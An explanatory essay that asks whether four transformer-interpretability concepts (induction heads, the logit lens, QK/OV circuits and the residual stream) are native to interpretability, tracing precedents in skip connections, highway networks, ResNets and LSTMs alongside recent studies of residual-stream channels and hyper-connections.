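# Are induction heads, the logit lens, attention-head circuits and the residual stream native to interpretability?

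## What would make an interpretability advance native?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what trained neural networks compute. Designers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its parameters, so nobody knows in advance what method the finished network will use. Researchers borrowed many of the tools they use to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into more readable components, to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. It also likens recent studies of language models to work from the 1990s that extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks.

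Interpretability researchers seem to have arrived at four advances from 2020 to 2023 by studying one architecture, the transformer: induction heads, the logit lens, the analysis of attention heads as circuits, and the picture of the transformer as a residual stream. An advance is native to interpretability if its central operation and its explanatory use have no earlier source outside interpretability research. Judging the four by that definition takes some knowledge of how a transformer works.

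### How a transformer predicts the next word

A transformer language model takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, represents each one as a vector of 1,600 numbers, and passes these vectors through 48 layers.

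For example, suppose a much smaller model has two layers, treats each word as one token, and receives the text "Ada Quill thanked Ada". The natural next word is "Quill".

The model first looks up each token's vector in its embedding matrix, W_E, and adds information about the token's position. It now holds four vectors, one per position, which it keeps separate from here on. Each layer then updates them in two steps, attention and an MLP.

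The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel, which are the only parts of the model that move information between positions. Each head multiplies the vector x at each position by three learned matrices to get a query (q = W_Q x), a key (k = W_K x) and a value (v = W_V x). To update the last position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position up to and including it, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix, W_O. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and W_V and W_O determine what information is moved.

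The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, usually producing a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length.

Neither step replaces the vector it received. Each adds its result to it:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

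These equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each step. The "x +" is the residual connection, or skip connection. Because of it, the vector at any position is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and this sum is called the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

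With no layers, the model would go straight from embedding to unembedding, and could at best learn which token tends to follow which. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. In the toy model, the equivalent guess after "Ada" is "Lovelace". If this direct route gives "Lovelace" a logit of 3, "the" 1 and "Quill" 0, and we ignore every other token, the softmax gives "Lovelace" a probability of 84 per cent and "Quill" 4 per cent.

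The heads change the outcome. A head in the first layer has already copied information about the preceding token, "Ada", into the position of "Quill". At the final "Ada", a head in the second layer forms a query that matches this information, puts nearly all its attention weight on "Quill", and adds a vector that raises the logit of "Quill" by 5. The probabilities become 87 per cent for "Quill" and 12 per cent for "Lovelace". We can attribute a share of a logit to one head because the unembedding is a linear map. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that applying this map to a sum of component outputs gives a sum of contributions to the logits.

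### The four candidates

The second-layer head in the example is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, described induction heads in December 2021, and Olsson and colleagues examined their role in larger models in 2022.

The 2021 paper also set out two of the other candidates, attention-head circuits and the residual stream. It rewrites each attention head as two matrix products, a QK circuit that determines where the head attends and an OV circuit that determines what it writes, and traces how one head's output enters another head's calculation. It treats the residual stream as a running sum that serves as a channel through which all the layers communicate.

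The logit lens is a year older. It comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, which applied GPT-2's own unembedding to vectors from its middle layers to see what the model would have predicted had it stopped there. In the toy model, applying the lens just before the second layer gives "Lovelace" a probability of 84 per cent. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), it learns an affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to apply before the unembedding, which gives better-calibrated predictions for the intermediate layers.

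### Three tests for a claimed precedent

"This was done before" can mean several things. A precedent in operation is earlier work that performed the same computation, for whatever purpose. A precedent in use is a special case, in which the earlier work performed that computation to explain what a trained network does. Transmission means that the later authors knew of the earlier work and drew on it. Either kind of precedent can exist without transmission.

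The history of the CT scanner shows how the three can be separate. A scanner sends X-rays through a body along many lines and measures how much each beam weakens. The mathematical problem is to recover a quantity at every point of a slice from its totals along straight lines. Allan Cormack, a physicist in Cape Town, took up the problem in the mid-1950s to improve radiotherapy planning. He assumed it had already been solved, searched the literature, found nothing, and worked out a solution himself. In his Nobel lecture, *Early Two-Dimensional Reconstruction and Recent Topics Stemming from It*, Cormack (1979) recalls that his papers of 1963 and 1964 drew "virtually no response", apart from a few curiosities such as a reprint request from a Swiss centre for avalanche research.

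Cormack learned only in the early 1970s that the mathematician Johann Radon had solved the line-integral problem in 1917. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold had encountered it in statistics in 1936, and Ronald Bracewell had worked on it in radio astronomy in 1956. Their work was a precedent for the operation but not for its medical use, and Cormack had not drawn on any of it.

The use also had a precedent, in Kiev. In 1957 Semyon Tetelbaum proposed reconstructing the inside of a body from X-ray projections, in an article translated as *About a Method of Obtaining Volumetric Images by Means of X-ray Radiation* (2020). The following year he, Korenblum and Tyutin worked out the mathematics for a fan-shaped beam, in a paper translated as *About one scheme of tomography* (2020). So the same operation served the same purpose more than five years before Cormack published. According to the translator,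 the 1957 article was neglected because few people could get hold of it and fewer could read it.

Godfrey Hounsfield, who built the first clinical scanner at the British company EMI and shared the 1979 Nobel Prize with Cormack, is a harder case. According to Nobel Prize's *With a little help from my friends*, he knew of neither Radon's work nor Cormack's. Skulls in the Stars' *The discovery, rediscovery, and re-rediscovery of computed tomography* (2008) recounts that he divided the slice into small cells and treated the measurements as 28,800 simultaneous equations in 6,400 unknowns, without using Radon's formula. This was the same operation as Radon's if the operation is recovering a slice from measurements along lines, but not if it is evaluating Radon's integral formula.

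The same difficulty will come up with the transformer. If an induction head is described only as looking something up, nearly everything in computing is a precedent for it, but if the description includes the softmax and the 1,600 dimensions, nothing is. A reasonable level of detail is the one at which the later authors explain why their idea works. For an induction head, that means finding an earlier match to the current token and copying what came after it. Earlier work that lacks either step is related to the induction head but isn't a precedent for it.

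An application can still be native if its precedent matches only in operation, because interpretability researchers found a new use for a computation that already existed elsewhere. If a precedent from outside interpretability matches in both operation and use, nothing is left to call native. Transmission determines whether the later authors borrowed the idea or rediscovered it, not whether the earlier work exists. Cormack's fruitless search is a reason not to read much into an author's sincere statement that nobody had done the thing before.

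### Where "outside" begins

Whether a precedent counts as external depends on its field, and there are three plausible places to draw the line.

The most lenient test counts an advance as native if it came from anywhere in machine learning. Only ideas from neuroscience, statistics, data compression and similar fields would then count as imported, and an idea that network designers had used for decades would still be native. A stricter test counts only ideas that came from interpretability itself. The choice matters for the residual stream because Elhage and colleagues trace its construction to highway networks and LSTMs, two earlier architectures whose inventors were trying to make networks train well, not to explain them.

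The narrowest definition of the field includes only *mechanistic* interpretability, partly for social reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount that Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020, when he worked on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. In 2021 his group turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing those since at least 2016, using attention maps, studies of single neurons, and probes, which are small classifiers that test what information a hidden vector holds. The newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums, and popular guides to their field often began the literature in 2021 or 2022. One such guide credited activation patching, which swaps internal activations between two runs of a model, to a 2022 paper, though Vig and colleagues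 and Geiger and colleagues had both applied it to neural networks in 2020.

NLP researchers complained publicly of reinvention. Much of the evidence Saphra and Wiegreffe cite for this is social media posts, which are better evidence that researchers were annoyed than that any particular finding had a precedent. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the same charge of "rediscovering" and the reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into what models do.

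An advance should count as native if it came from interpretability as a whole, which includes anyone who examined the inside of a trained network to explain it, whatever they called the work. Barez and colleagues take a similar view when they count Elman's 1991 study of a recurrent network as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, decades before the term existed. If the logit lens, for example, had a precedent in NLP research from 2018, it would still be native, but the idea would have arisen earlier within interpretability and other people would deserve the credit.

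### Findings, techniques, notations and framings

The four candidates are also different sorts of thing, and a precedent means something different for each.

Techniques are easy to import from other fields because a technique is a procedure that runs on any object that supplies the right kind of input. Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most. Statisticians had developed it between 1901 and 1933, long before recurrent networks existed, and he could apply it unchanged to hidden vectors. The logit lens is also a technique, so it could in principle have come from another field.

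An empirical finding about trained transformers cannot come from another field, because it describes how particular models turned out, and there were no transformers before 2017. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads formed in models with two attention layers but not in models with one, and no theorem or experiment from before 2017 contained that fact. But this test is too easy, because it makes induction heads native almost by definition. The rule that the heads carry out can have a precedent, so a more useful test is whether anyone had described that rule earlier or had found another kind of network following it.

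The logit lens also led to a discovery about GPT-2, which is that its middle layers gave sensible guesses. Multiplying a middle-layer vector by the unembedding always produces logits, but they need not make sense. nostalgebraist points out that one can imagine a model that performs exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the method would yield nonsense on that model. An older use of the same multiplication on some other network would therefore be a precedent for the technique, but not for the discovery about GPT-2.

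The QK and OV circuits are largely notation, a way of writing down something that people could already compute. Multiplying a head's matrices together doesn't change its output, and Elhage and colleagues remark that running a model in that form would be "horribly inefficient". The benefit is to the person reading the weights. A precedent for a notation like this would be an earlier paper that writes out the same decomposition, which is about as clear as evidence of priority gets. The circuits that researchers then find with the notation are findings, however, and have to be judged as such.

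The last kind of advance, a framing, is a proposal about what to treat as the main object of study. The residual stream is the clearest example among the four concepts. The additions were in the architecture's equations from the start, and the proposal was to treat the running sum as the channel through which layers communicate. Framings are the hardest kind to assign a date to, because engineers can build the same sum into a network without regarding it as a channel, and an author can call something a channel in passing without using the idea. Dating a framing therefore has to depend mostly on the test of use, and an old diagram with the same arrows is weak evidence that the framing already existed.

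## What does it mean to treat the residual stream as a communication channel?

Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a channel because it is a running sum that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from it with one linear map, computes something, and writes the result back with another. Any later layer can then read that result. Other researchers often call the vector at each position an embedding. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" partly because the vector often seems to hold information about other tokens, as the one at "Quill" does in the toy model.

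### Virtual weights and the choice of axes

Suppose an early layer computes some internal values a and writes them with its output matrix W_O. When a later layer reads, the stream contains the embedding x₀ and everything written since:

x = x₀ + W_O a + (what the other layers wrote)

The later layer multiplies this by its input matrix W_I, and one of the resulting terms is W_I W_O a. The product W_I W_O therefore acts like a set of weights running directly from the early layer to the later one, although the architecture has no such connection. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights. If both layers are MLPs, each entry of the product measures how strongly one neuron feeds another. If the later layer is an attention head, W_I can be its query, key or value matrix. The formula is the same for neighbouring layers and for layers forty apart, because the skip connection passes the vector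 on unchanged. ResNets, the image networks that made skip connections popular, apply a nonlinear function either to the stream itself or to what each layer reads from it, so their matrices don't multiply out as simply.

Rotating the whole stream makes no difference to the model's behaviour. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replace every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding, by RW_O, and every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding, by W_I Rᵀ. Every vector in the stream changes from x to Rx, but the virtual weights stay the same:

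(W_I Rᵀ)(R W_O) = W_I W_O

Attention scores and logits stay the same too. Two models can therefore behave identically with different numbers in their streams, and nothing in the architecture gives the seventeenth number a particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis. An MLP's hidden layer does have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

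The rotation has to be the same at every layer, because the model can only add vectors that use the same coordinates. If the rotation changed at each layer, as in the model nostalgebraist imagined, the layers themselves would have to do the rotating.

### Subspaces and bandwidth

Layers can use the stream at the same time without disturbing each other. Take a stream of four numbers that starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). Layer 1 computes the number 3 and writes it along the direction (0, 1, 1, 0). Layer 2 computes 5 and writes it along (0, 1, −1, 0). The stream is now

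(1, 0, 0, 0) + 3·(0, 1, 1, 0) + 5·(0, 1, −1, 0) = (1, 8, −2, 0)

Neither 3 nor 5 appears in it, but both are easy to recover. Layer 3 reads with the weights (0, ½, ½, 0) and gets ½·8 + ½·(−2) = 3. Layer 4 reads with (0, ½, −½, 0) and gets 5. The virtual weight from layer 1 to layer 3 is 1, and the one from layer 2 to layer 3 is 0. The two messages occupy separate subspaces, which here are two perpendicular lines. If layer 2 had instead written along (0, 1, 0, 0), which isn't perpendicular to layer 1's direction, layer 3 would have read 5.5.

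An attention head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds to tens of thousands, so heads can easily use separate subspaces. The token embeddings and unembeddings also take up a fairly small share of the dimensions. MLPs are the main source of crowding, because each one usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues consider the middle of a 50-layer model, where 25 MLPs have already written to the stream and another 25 have yet to read from it, so there are 100 times as many neurons as stream dimensions on each side.

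A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so these neurons can't all have private channels. They can use nearly perpendicular directions, of which there are far more, but this causes some interference. This arrangement, known as superposition, makes the contents of the stream hard to interpret, so Elhage and colleagues preferred to study the virtual weights that run through the stream.

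A message stays in the sum until some layer cancels it. In the example, a layer could read the 3 and write −3·(0, 1, 1, 0), which would leave (1, 5, −5, 0). Layer 3's weights would then give 0, and layer 4 would still get 5. A neuron that does this has input and output weights pointing in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues found such MLP neurons, and also attention heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back something like the negative of what they read. They described these as hints of "memory management" and noted that such components might erase information only in some contexts. According to their paper's statement of contributions, Nelson Elhage's discovery of evidence for these neurons informed the channel framing, so the framing came partly from studying trained models and partly from rearranging an equation.

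### Do trained models have separate channels?

The algebra shows that a transformer can have separate channels, but only experiments can show whether training produces them. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) looks for them in GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions. It starts with heads whose roles were known from earlier work on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce the attention that a head in layer 9 gives to "John", and the layer-9 head then copies "Mary".

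Elhage and colleagues measured the connection between two heads by the size of the product of their matrices, relative to the sizes of the individual matrices. In GPT-2 small this score was mostly noise, and pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues got a much clearer signal by splitting each head's matrix into 64 components, each reading along one direction and writing along one direction. One component of a layer-8 head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head. Deleting the top-scoring component of a single head usually reduced the layer-9 head's preference for "Mary" by 7 to 14 per cent. Some fairly narrow channel was guaranteed, because a head in GPT-2 small can write to at most 64 dimensions, but Merullo and colleagues found that just one or two dimensions carried much of the signal.

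These channels could also fill up. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one of them in a different order, and had it supply the missing one. By varying three of the components, they could move the layer-9 head's attention from one object to another. Each object had its own region of this three-dimensional space, and the regions became small and fragmented at around nine or ten objects. Setting the components to the correct region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects, and to about 51 per cent with eight, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This is direct evidence of limited bandwidth, though in one small model that researchers already knew well. The method found no comparable channel between a previous-token head and an induction head, the connection that produces "Quill" in the toy model.

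Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated the same kind of score for every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, without starting from known circuits. The baseline is exactly 1/d, the expected squared score for randomly oriented matrices in a stream of d dimensions. In the trained models, between 70 and 89 per cent of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from this baseline. In untrained models, 2 to 3 per cent were that far above it and 2 to 3 per cent that far below.

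Wang measured how strongly earlier heads feed the keys of later ones in GPT-2 small, and found that 55 per cent of pairs were more strongly connected than chance and 34 per cent were less. The heads in the less connected pairs use subspaces that are closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. For every induction head, a previous-token head was the most strongly connected of the heads feeding its keys, so the connection that Merullo and colleagues couldn't isolate in a few dimensions shows up in the full matrices.

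Wang also used the scores to pick out two directions in each stream. Deleting them in six models removed 82 to 96 per cent of the models' ability to continue a repeated random sequence, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3 per cent. Deleting the chosen directions also raised loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the three GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 in the three Pythia models. Guessing uniformly from 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models could hardly predict anything. The GPT-2 results are therefore better evidence of a channel that matters especially for copying. Wang also cautions that the weights show which components could communicate, but not which ones do on a particular text.

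### Layer normalisation and preferred axes

The derivation of virtual weights left out layer normalisation. Before a layer reads the stream, this step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues note that everything except the division can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. The division only multiplies the vector by one number, but that number depends on everything in the stream.

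This weakens the separation between channels. Many recent models use a simpler normalisation that divides by the root mean square of the entries. The root mean square of the stream (1, 8, −2, 0) is 4.15, so layer 3 would read 3/4.15 = 0.72. If layer 2 had written nothing, the stream would be (1, 3, 3, 0) and layer 3 would read 1.38. Layer 2 has roughly halved layer 1's message without writing anything in its direction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports that the length of the stream vector grows exponentially with depth in several models. An early message can therefore stay unchanged in the sum while making up a shrinking share of what later layers read.

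Components read from and write to the residual stream linearly, but the computation inside an MLP and the calculation of attention weights are nonlinear. Virtual weights describe one step, from the component that writes a message to the one that reads it. They don't describe how the message affects the logits after it has passed through several more layers.

Trained models also don't fit the claim that all axes are alike. *BERT Busters* (2021), published seven months before the framework paper, found a handful of coordinates that mattered far more than the rest. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001 per cent of a model's parameters but significantly disrupted its performance. The effect appeared in six models related to BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and to varying degrees in four others, including GPT-2.

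The likely cause is the training algorithm. Most developers train transformers with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter based on a running record of that parameter's gradients. If we rotated the stream, the model would compute the same function, but Adam would update it differently. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes the effect to Adam and rules out layer normalisation and rounding errors.

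*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested the explanation by training GPT-2 models with different algorithms and measuring kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the similar algorithm RMSProp, and about 3 with plain stochastic gradient descent. The model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent also predicted text worst, so it might have lacked extreme values because it was trained less well. But *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that rotating the basis in which Adam works removes the extreme values with no loss of performance, which is hard to explain by poorer training.

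Researchers disagree about whether the extreme values do anything useful. *S2D* treats their size as mostly an accident of optimisation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they have a function, because a very large entry makes the normalisation step shrink all the others. Both could be right if models benefit from one very large component and Adam aligns it with a coordinate axis.

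### What remains when the sum changes

Since 2024 engineers have been experimenting with replacements for the plain sum. In hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced that year, the model has n parallel streams, typically four. If X is a table with one row per stream, each layer performs the update

X′ = H_res X + H_post · layer(H_pre X)

H_pre combines the streams into a single input for the layer, H_post distributes the layer's output among them, and H_res mixes the streams with each other. With one stream and all three set to 1, this is the ordinary residual connection.

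Hyper-connections leave virtual weights almost unchanged. The three new maps combine whole streams without mixing the entries within a vector, so a later layer receives an earlier layer's output through the same W_I W_O as before, multiplied by a single number that depends on the routing between them. That number is always 1 in an ordinary transformer, but with hyper-connections it varies between pairs of layers and can also depend on the token. An interpretability researcher therefore has to run the model to find out how strong a connection is.

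The mixing matrices can make training unstable, because a signal that crosses many layers is multiplied by many of them. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that the product of these matrices could amplify signals nearly 3,000-fold in a 27-billion-parameter model, and that the loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps. In their version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, the entries of H_res can't be negative and every row and column must add up to one. Suppose two streams contain 10 and 0, and H_res has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). One step of mixing gives 9 and 1, another gives 8.2 and 1.8, and the total stays at 10. In practice the constraint holds only approximately, and the largest amplification was about 1.6-fold.

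The constraint also restores the running sum. Because the columns of H_res add up to one, mixing doesn't change the total over all the streams, and each layer adds a multiple of its output to that total. The total therefore follows the ordinary residual equation, although the layers read weighted combinations of the streams and not the total itself.

In DeepSeek's own tests on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 43.8 with ordinary residual connections, 48.9 with hyper-connections and 51.0 with the constrained version. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the corresponding scores were 59.0, 63.0 and 63.4. The constrained version's final training loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and using four streams added 6.7 per cent to the training time. DeepSeek has since used the constrained version in the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

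Xie and colleagues write that hyper-connections help by separating the stream's "information capacity" from the width of the layers' input. This applies the bandwidth argument to engineering, though the shared vocabulary doesn't establish that they took the idea from interpretability research.

Trained models may not make much use of the extra streams. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that the streams often mixed little after an early stage, and that one stream carried most of the signal. The models they studied behaved more like ordinary single-stream transformers than the design suggests. Giving the streams different starting points reduced the imbalance and improved performance. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) cautions that such patterns don't by themselves prove the other streams redundant. *Ablate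 and Rescue* (2026) tested this by disrupting and restoring streams, and found that some duplicated each other's information while others held complementary information.

Attention Residuals, which the Kimi Team proposed in 2026, are a more radical change. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the input to layer l:

inputₗ = α₀e + α₁o₁ + … + αₗ₋₁oₗ₋₁

Here e is the embedding and o₁, o₂ and so on are the outputs of the earlier layers. The model calculates the weights α by comparing a learned query for layer l with each earlier output, then applying a softmax, which makes the weights positive and add up to one. A plain sum gives every earlier output the same weight. As *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains, layer 30 of an ordinary transformer therefore can't read layer 3's output separately, because the sum has already mixed it with everything else.

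The full version of Attention Residuals has no running sum. Virtual weights still exist, multiplied by the relevant α, and rotating all the vectors together still changes nothing. But a later layer can give an old output a weight near zero, so there is less need for any neuron to erase it. The model has to keep every earlier output in memory. Another version uses less memory by grouping the layers into blocks and keeping one total for each. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), an 80-billion-parameter model, uses blocks of eight, counting attention and MLP steps separately, and within each block the outputs still accumulate in a plain sum.

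## Which earlier accounts of skip connections anticipated the residual stream?

The running sum came from engineers who wanted to train networks with many steps of computation. Training uses the gradient, which is how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly. The training algorithm calculates it backwards from the output, multiplying at each step by a factor that depends on the weights. If that factor is 0.9 at every step, the gradient shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, and training barely changes the weights in the early steps. This is called the vanishing gradient problem.

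### From memory cells to a clean sum

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, tackled the problem in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and reuse the same weights at every step. Their network, the LSTM, stores information in memory cells that update by addition:

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

Here g_t is a candidate value computed from the current input, and the gate i_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that value enters the cell. The old value is multiplied by exactly 1, so the training signal doesn't shrink along this path. The abstract of *Long Short-Term Memory* reports that the network could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. A memory cell therefore holds a running sum, over time rather than over layers, of what the network has written to it. Later versions also multiply the old value by a forget gate, which lets the cell discard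 what it holds.

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, applied the idea to layers. The borrowing is explicit, and a footnote in their longer paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), adds that their pilot experiments used a block closely resembling an LSTM block "unrolled in time". The simpler version they published was

y = T(x) · H(x) + (1 − T(x)) · x

H is an ordinary layer and T is a gate with a separate value for each entry of the vector. The layer copies its input where T is 0 and replaces it with H's output where T is 1. An early layer's output therefore shrinks as later layers replace parts of it. If T were 0.1 in each of the next 20 layers, 12 per cent of it would remain. The gates also give the axes a meaning. They act on each entry separately, so rotating the vectors would change what the network computes.

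Srivastava and colleagues also examined how their trained networks used these paths. In networks with 50 hidden layers, most entries stayed constant across many consecutive layers. Most of the change happened in about the first 15 layers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in about the first 40 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Different inputs also opened different gates. The researchers concluded that the gates, besides helping with training, were "heavily used to route information in a trained network". This was already interpretability research by the broad definition, and it treated the skip path as a route for information.

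He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, dropped the gates. They had noticed that extra layers could make an ordinary network worse even on its own training data. On CIFAR-10, which is like CIFAR-100 but with ten categories, a 56-layer network had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. The extra layers only had to copy their input to do no harm, but training failed to find that solution. In a ResNet, each block therefore computes a correction to its input:

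x_{l+1} = max(0, x_l + F(x_l))

The outer function, a ReLU, sets negative entries to zero. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, increasing the depth from 18 to 34 layers raised an ordinary network's error from 27.9 to 28.5 per cent but lowered a ResNet's from 27.9 to 25.0 per cent.

Because of the ReLU, the vector isn't quite a running sum. Suppose an entry starts at 2, one block adds −5, and the next adds 4. A running sum would give 1, but the ReLU turns the intermediate −3 into 0, so the entry ends up as 4.

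He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, fixed this by moving the ReLU inside the block, before the weights. They moved batch normalisation there too, a step that rescales values using statistics from a batch of examples. The update became x_{l+1} = x_l + F(x_l), and applying it repeatedly gives

x_L = x₀ + F(x₀) + F(x₁) + … + F(x_{L−1})

This is the equation of the residual stream, published more than five years before Elhage and colleagues' version. The 2016 paper also explains that the equation means a signal can pass directly from any block to any other. It calls the path "clean" when it contains only addition.

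"Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" tested how changes to the skip path affected a 110-layer network's error on CIFAR-10. With plain copying, the error was 6.61 per cent. Halving both the copied vector and the block's output raised it to 12.35, the best highway-style gating gave 8.70, and a learned matrix on the skip path gave 12.22. The matrix could have learned to copy its input exactly, so the higher error came from harder training, not from a limit on what the network could represent. Keeping plain copying and moving the ReLU and normalisation inside the block lowered the error to 6.37. The running sum was still interrupted at two blocks in the CIFAR networks, where the image grid shrank and the vectors changed size. A transformer's vectors keep the same length throughout, so its sum runs from the embedding to the unembedding.

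Researchers still argue about who deserves credit for residual connections. Schmidhuber, who co-wrote both the LSTM and highway papers, gives his own timeline in *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025). Whoever is right, the idea of adding a layer's input to its output came from outside interpretability.

### Unravelling a network into paths

In May 2016, two months after the paper on identity mappings, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, used the same sum to explain how trained ResNets behave. They started with three blocks:

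y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁)

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

At each of the three blocks, data can go through f or skip it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes from input to output. One skips every block, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. A network of n blocks has 2ⁿ routes.

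The routes are easiest to see if each block just multiplies a single number by a constant. Let the constants be 1, 2 and ½. The network then multiplies its input by (1 + 1)(1 + 2)(1 + ½) = 9, and multiplying out the brackets gives one term per route:

1 + 1 + 2 + ½ + 2 + ½ + 1 + 1 = 9

Deleting the second block leaves the four routes that avoid it, whose contributions sum to 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3. A network without skip connections has only one route, and deleting any block cuts it.

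Veit and colleagues tested this on a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks and a 15-layer VGG, an older design without skip connections. Both networks were trained normally on CIFAR-10 and not retrained after the deletions. Deleting any single layer reduced the VGG's accuracy to chance. In the ResNet, deleting most single blocks had no noticeable effect, and only the few blocks that shrink the image grid made a modest difference. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

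When they deleted more blocks, the error rose smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, the error was still around 20 per cent, although only 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand, remained. (The paper gives roughly one in a million, which seems to be a mistake.) When they swapped random pairs of blocks, so that some late processing ran before early processing, the error again rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

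Srivastava and colleagues, who developed highway networks, had already tried something similar in 2015. They closed all the gates in one layer at a time, which forced that layer to copy its input. On MNIST, closing an early layer raised the error significantly, but closing any of layers 15 to 45 had much less effect. Veit and colleagues added an account in terms of paths, a comparison with a network without skip connections, and tests that removed or reordered many blocks at once.

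They then asked which paths training relies on. More than 95 per cent of paths pass through between 19 and 35 of the 54 blocks, just as most sequences of 54 coin tosses contain about 27 heads. To measure the gradient on a path of a given length, they ran the whole network forwards, then sent the gradient back through that many randomly chosen blocks and skipped the rest. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. They multiplied the typical gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length and found that nearly all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths.

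As a check, they trained another network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks for each batch of examples, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 for the full network, a difference that is not statistically significant. They concluded that skip connections provide short paths that avoid most of a network's depth, rather than carrying the gradient through all of it as others had supposed.

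### How literally to take "ensemble"

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged, so losing one member does little harm and each new member helps less than the last. Veit and colleagues claim that the paths through a ResNet don't depend strongly on each other, and that performance falls smoothly as paths are removed, as it would in an ensemble. They say that ResNets are not strictly ensembles, however.

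*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offered further support with networks that had several functions side by side in each block. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error of 6.42 per cent on CIFAR-10. ResNets with 110 layers and about the same number of parameters had errors of 6.61 and 6.37 per cent, depending on where the ReLU went. But an 8-layer version with 23 functions per block did worse, at 7.37 per cent, so some depth was still useful. And even when a shallow network matches a deep one, the two may work in different ways.

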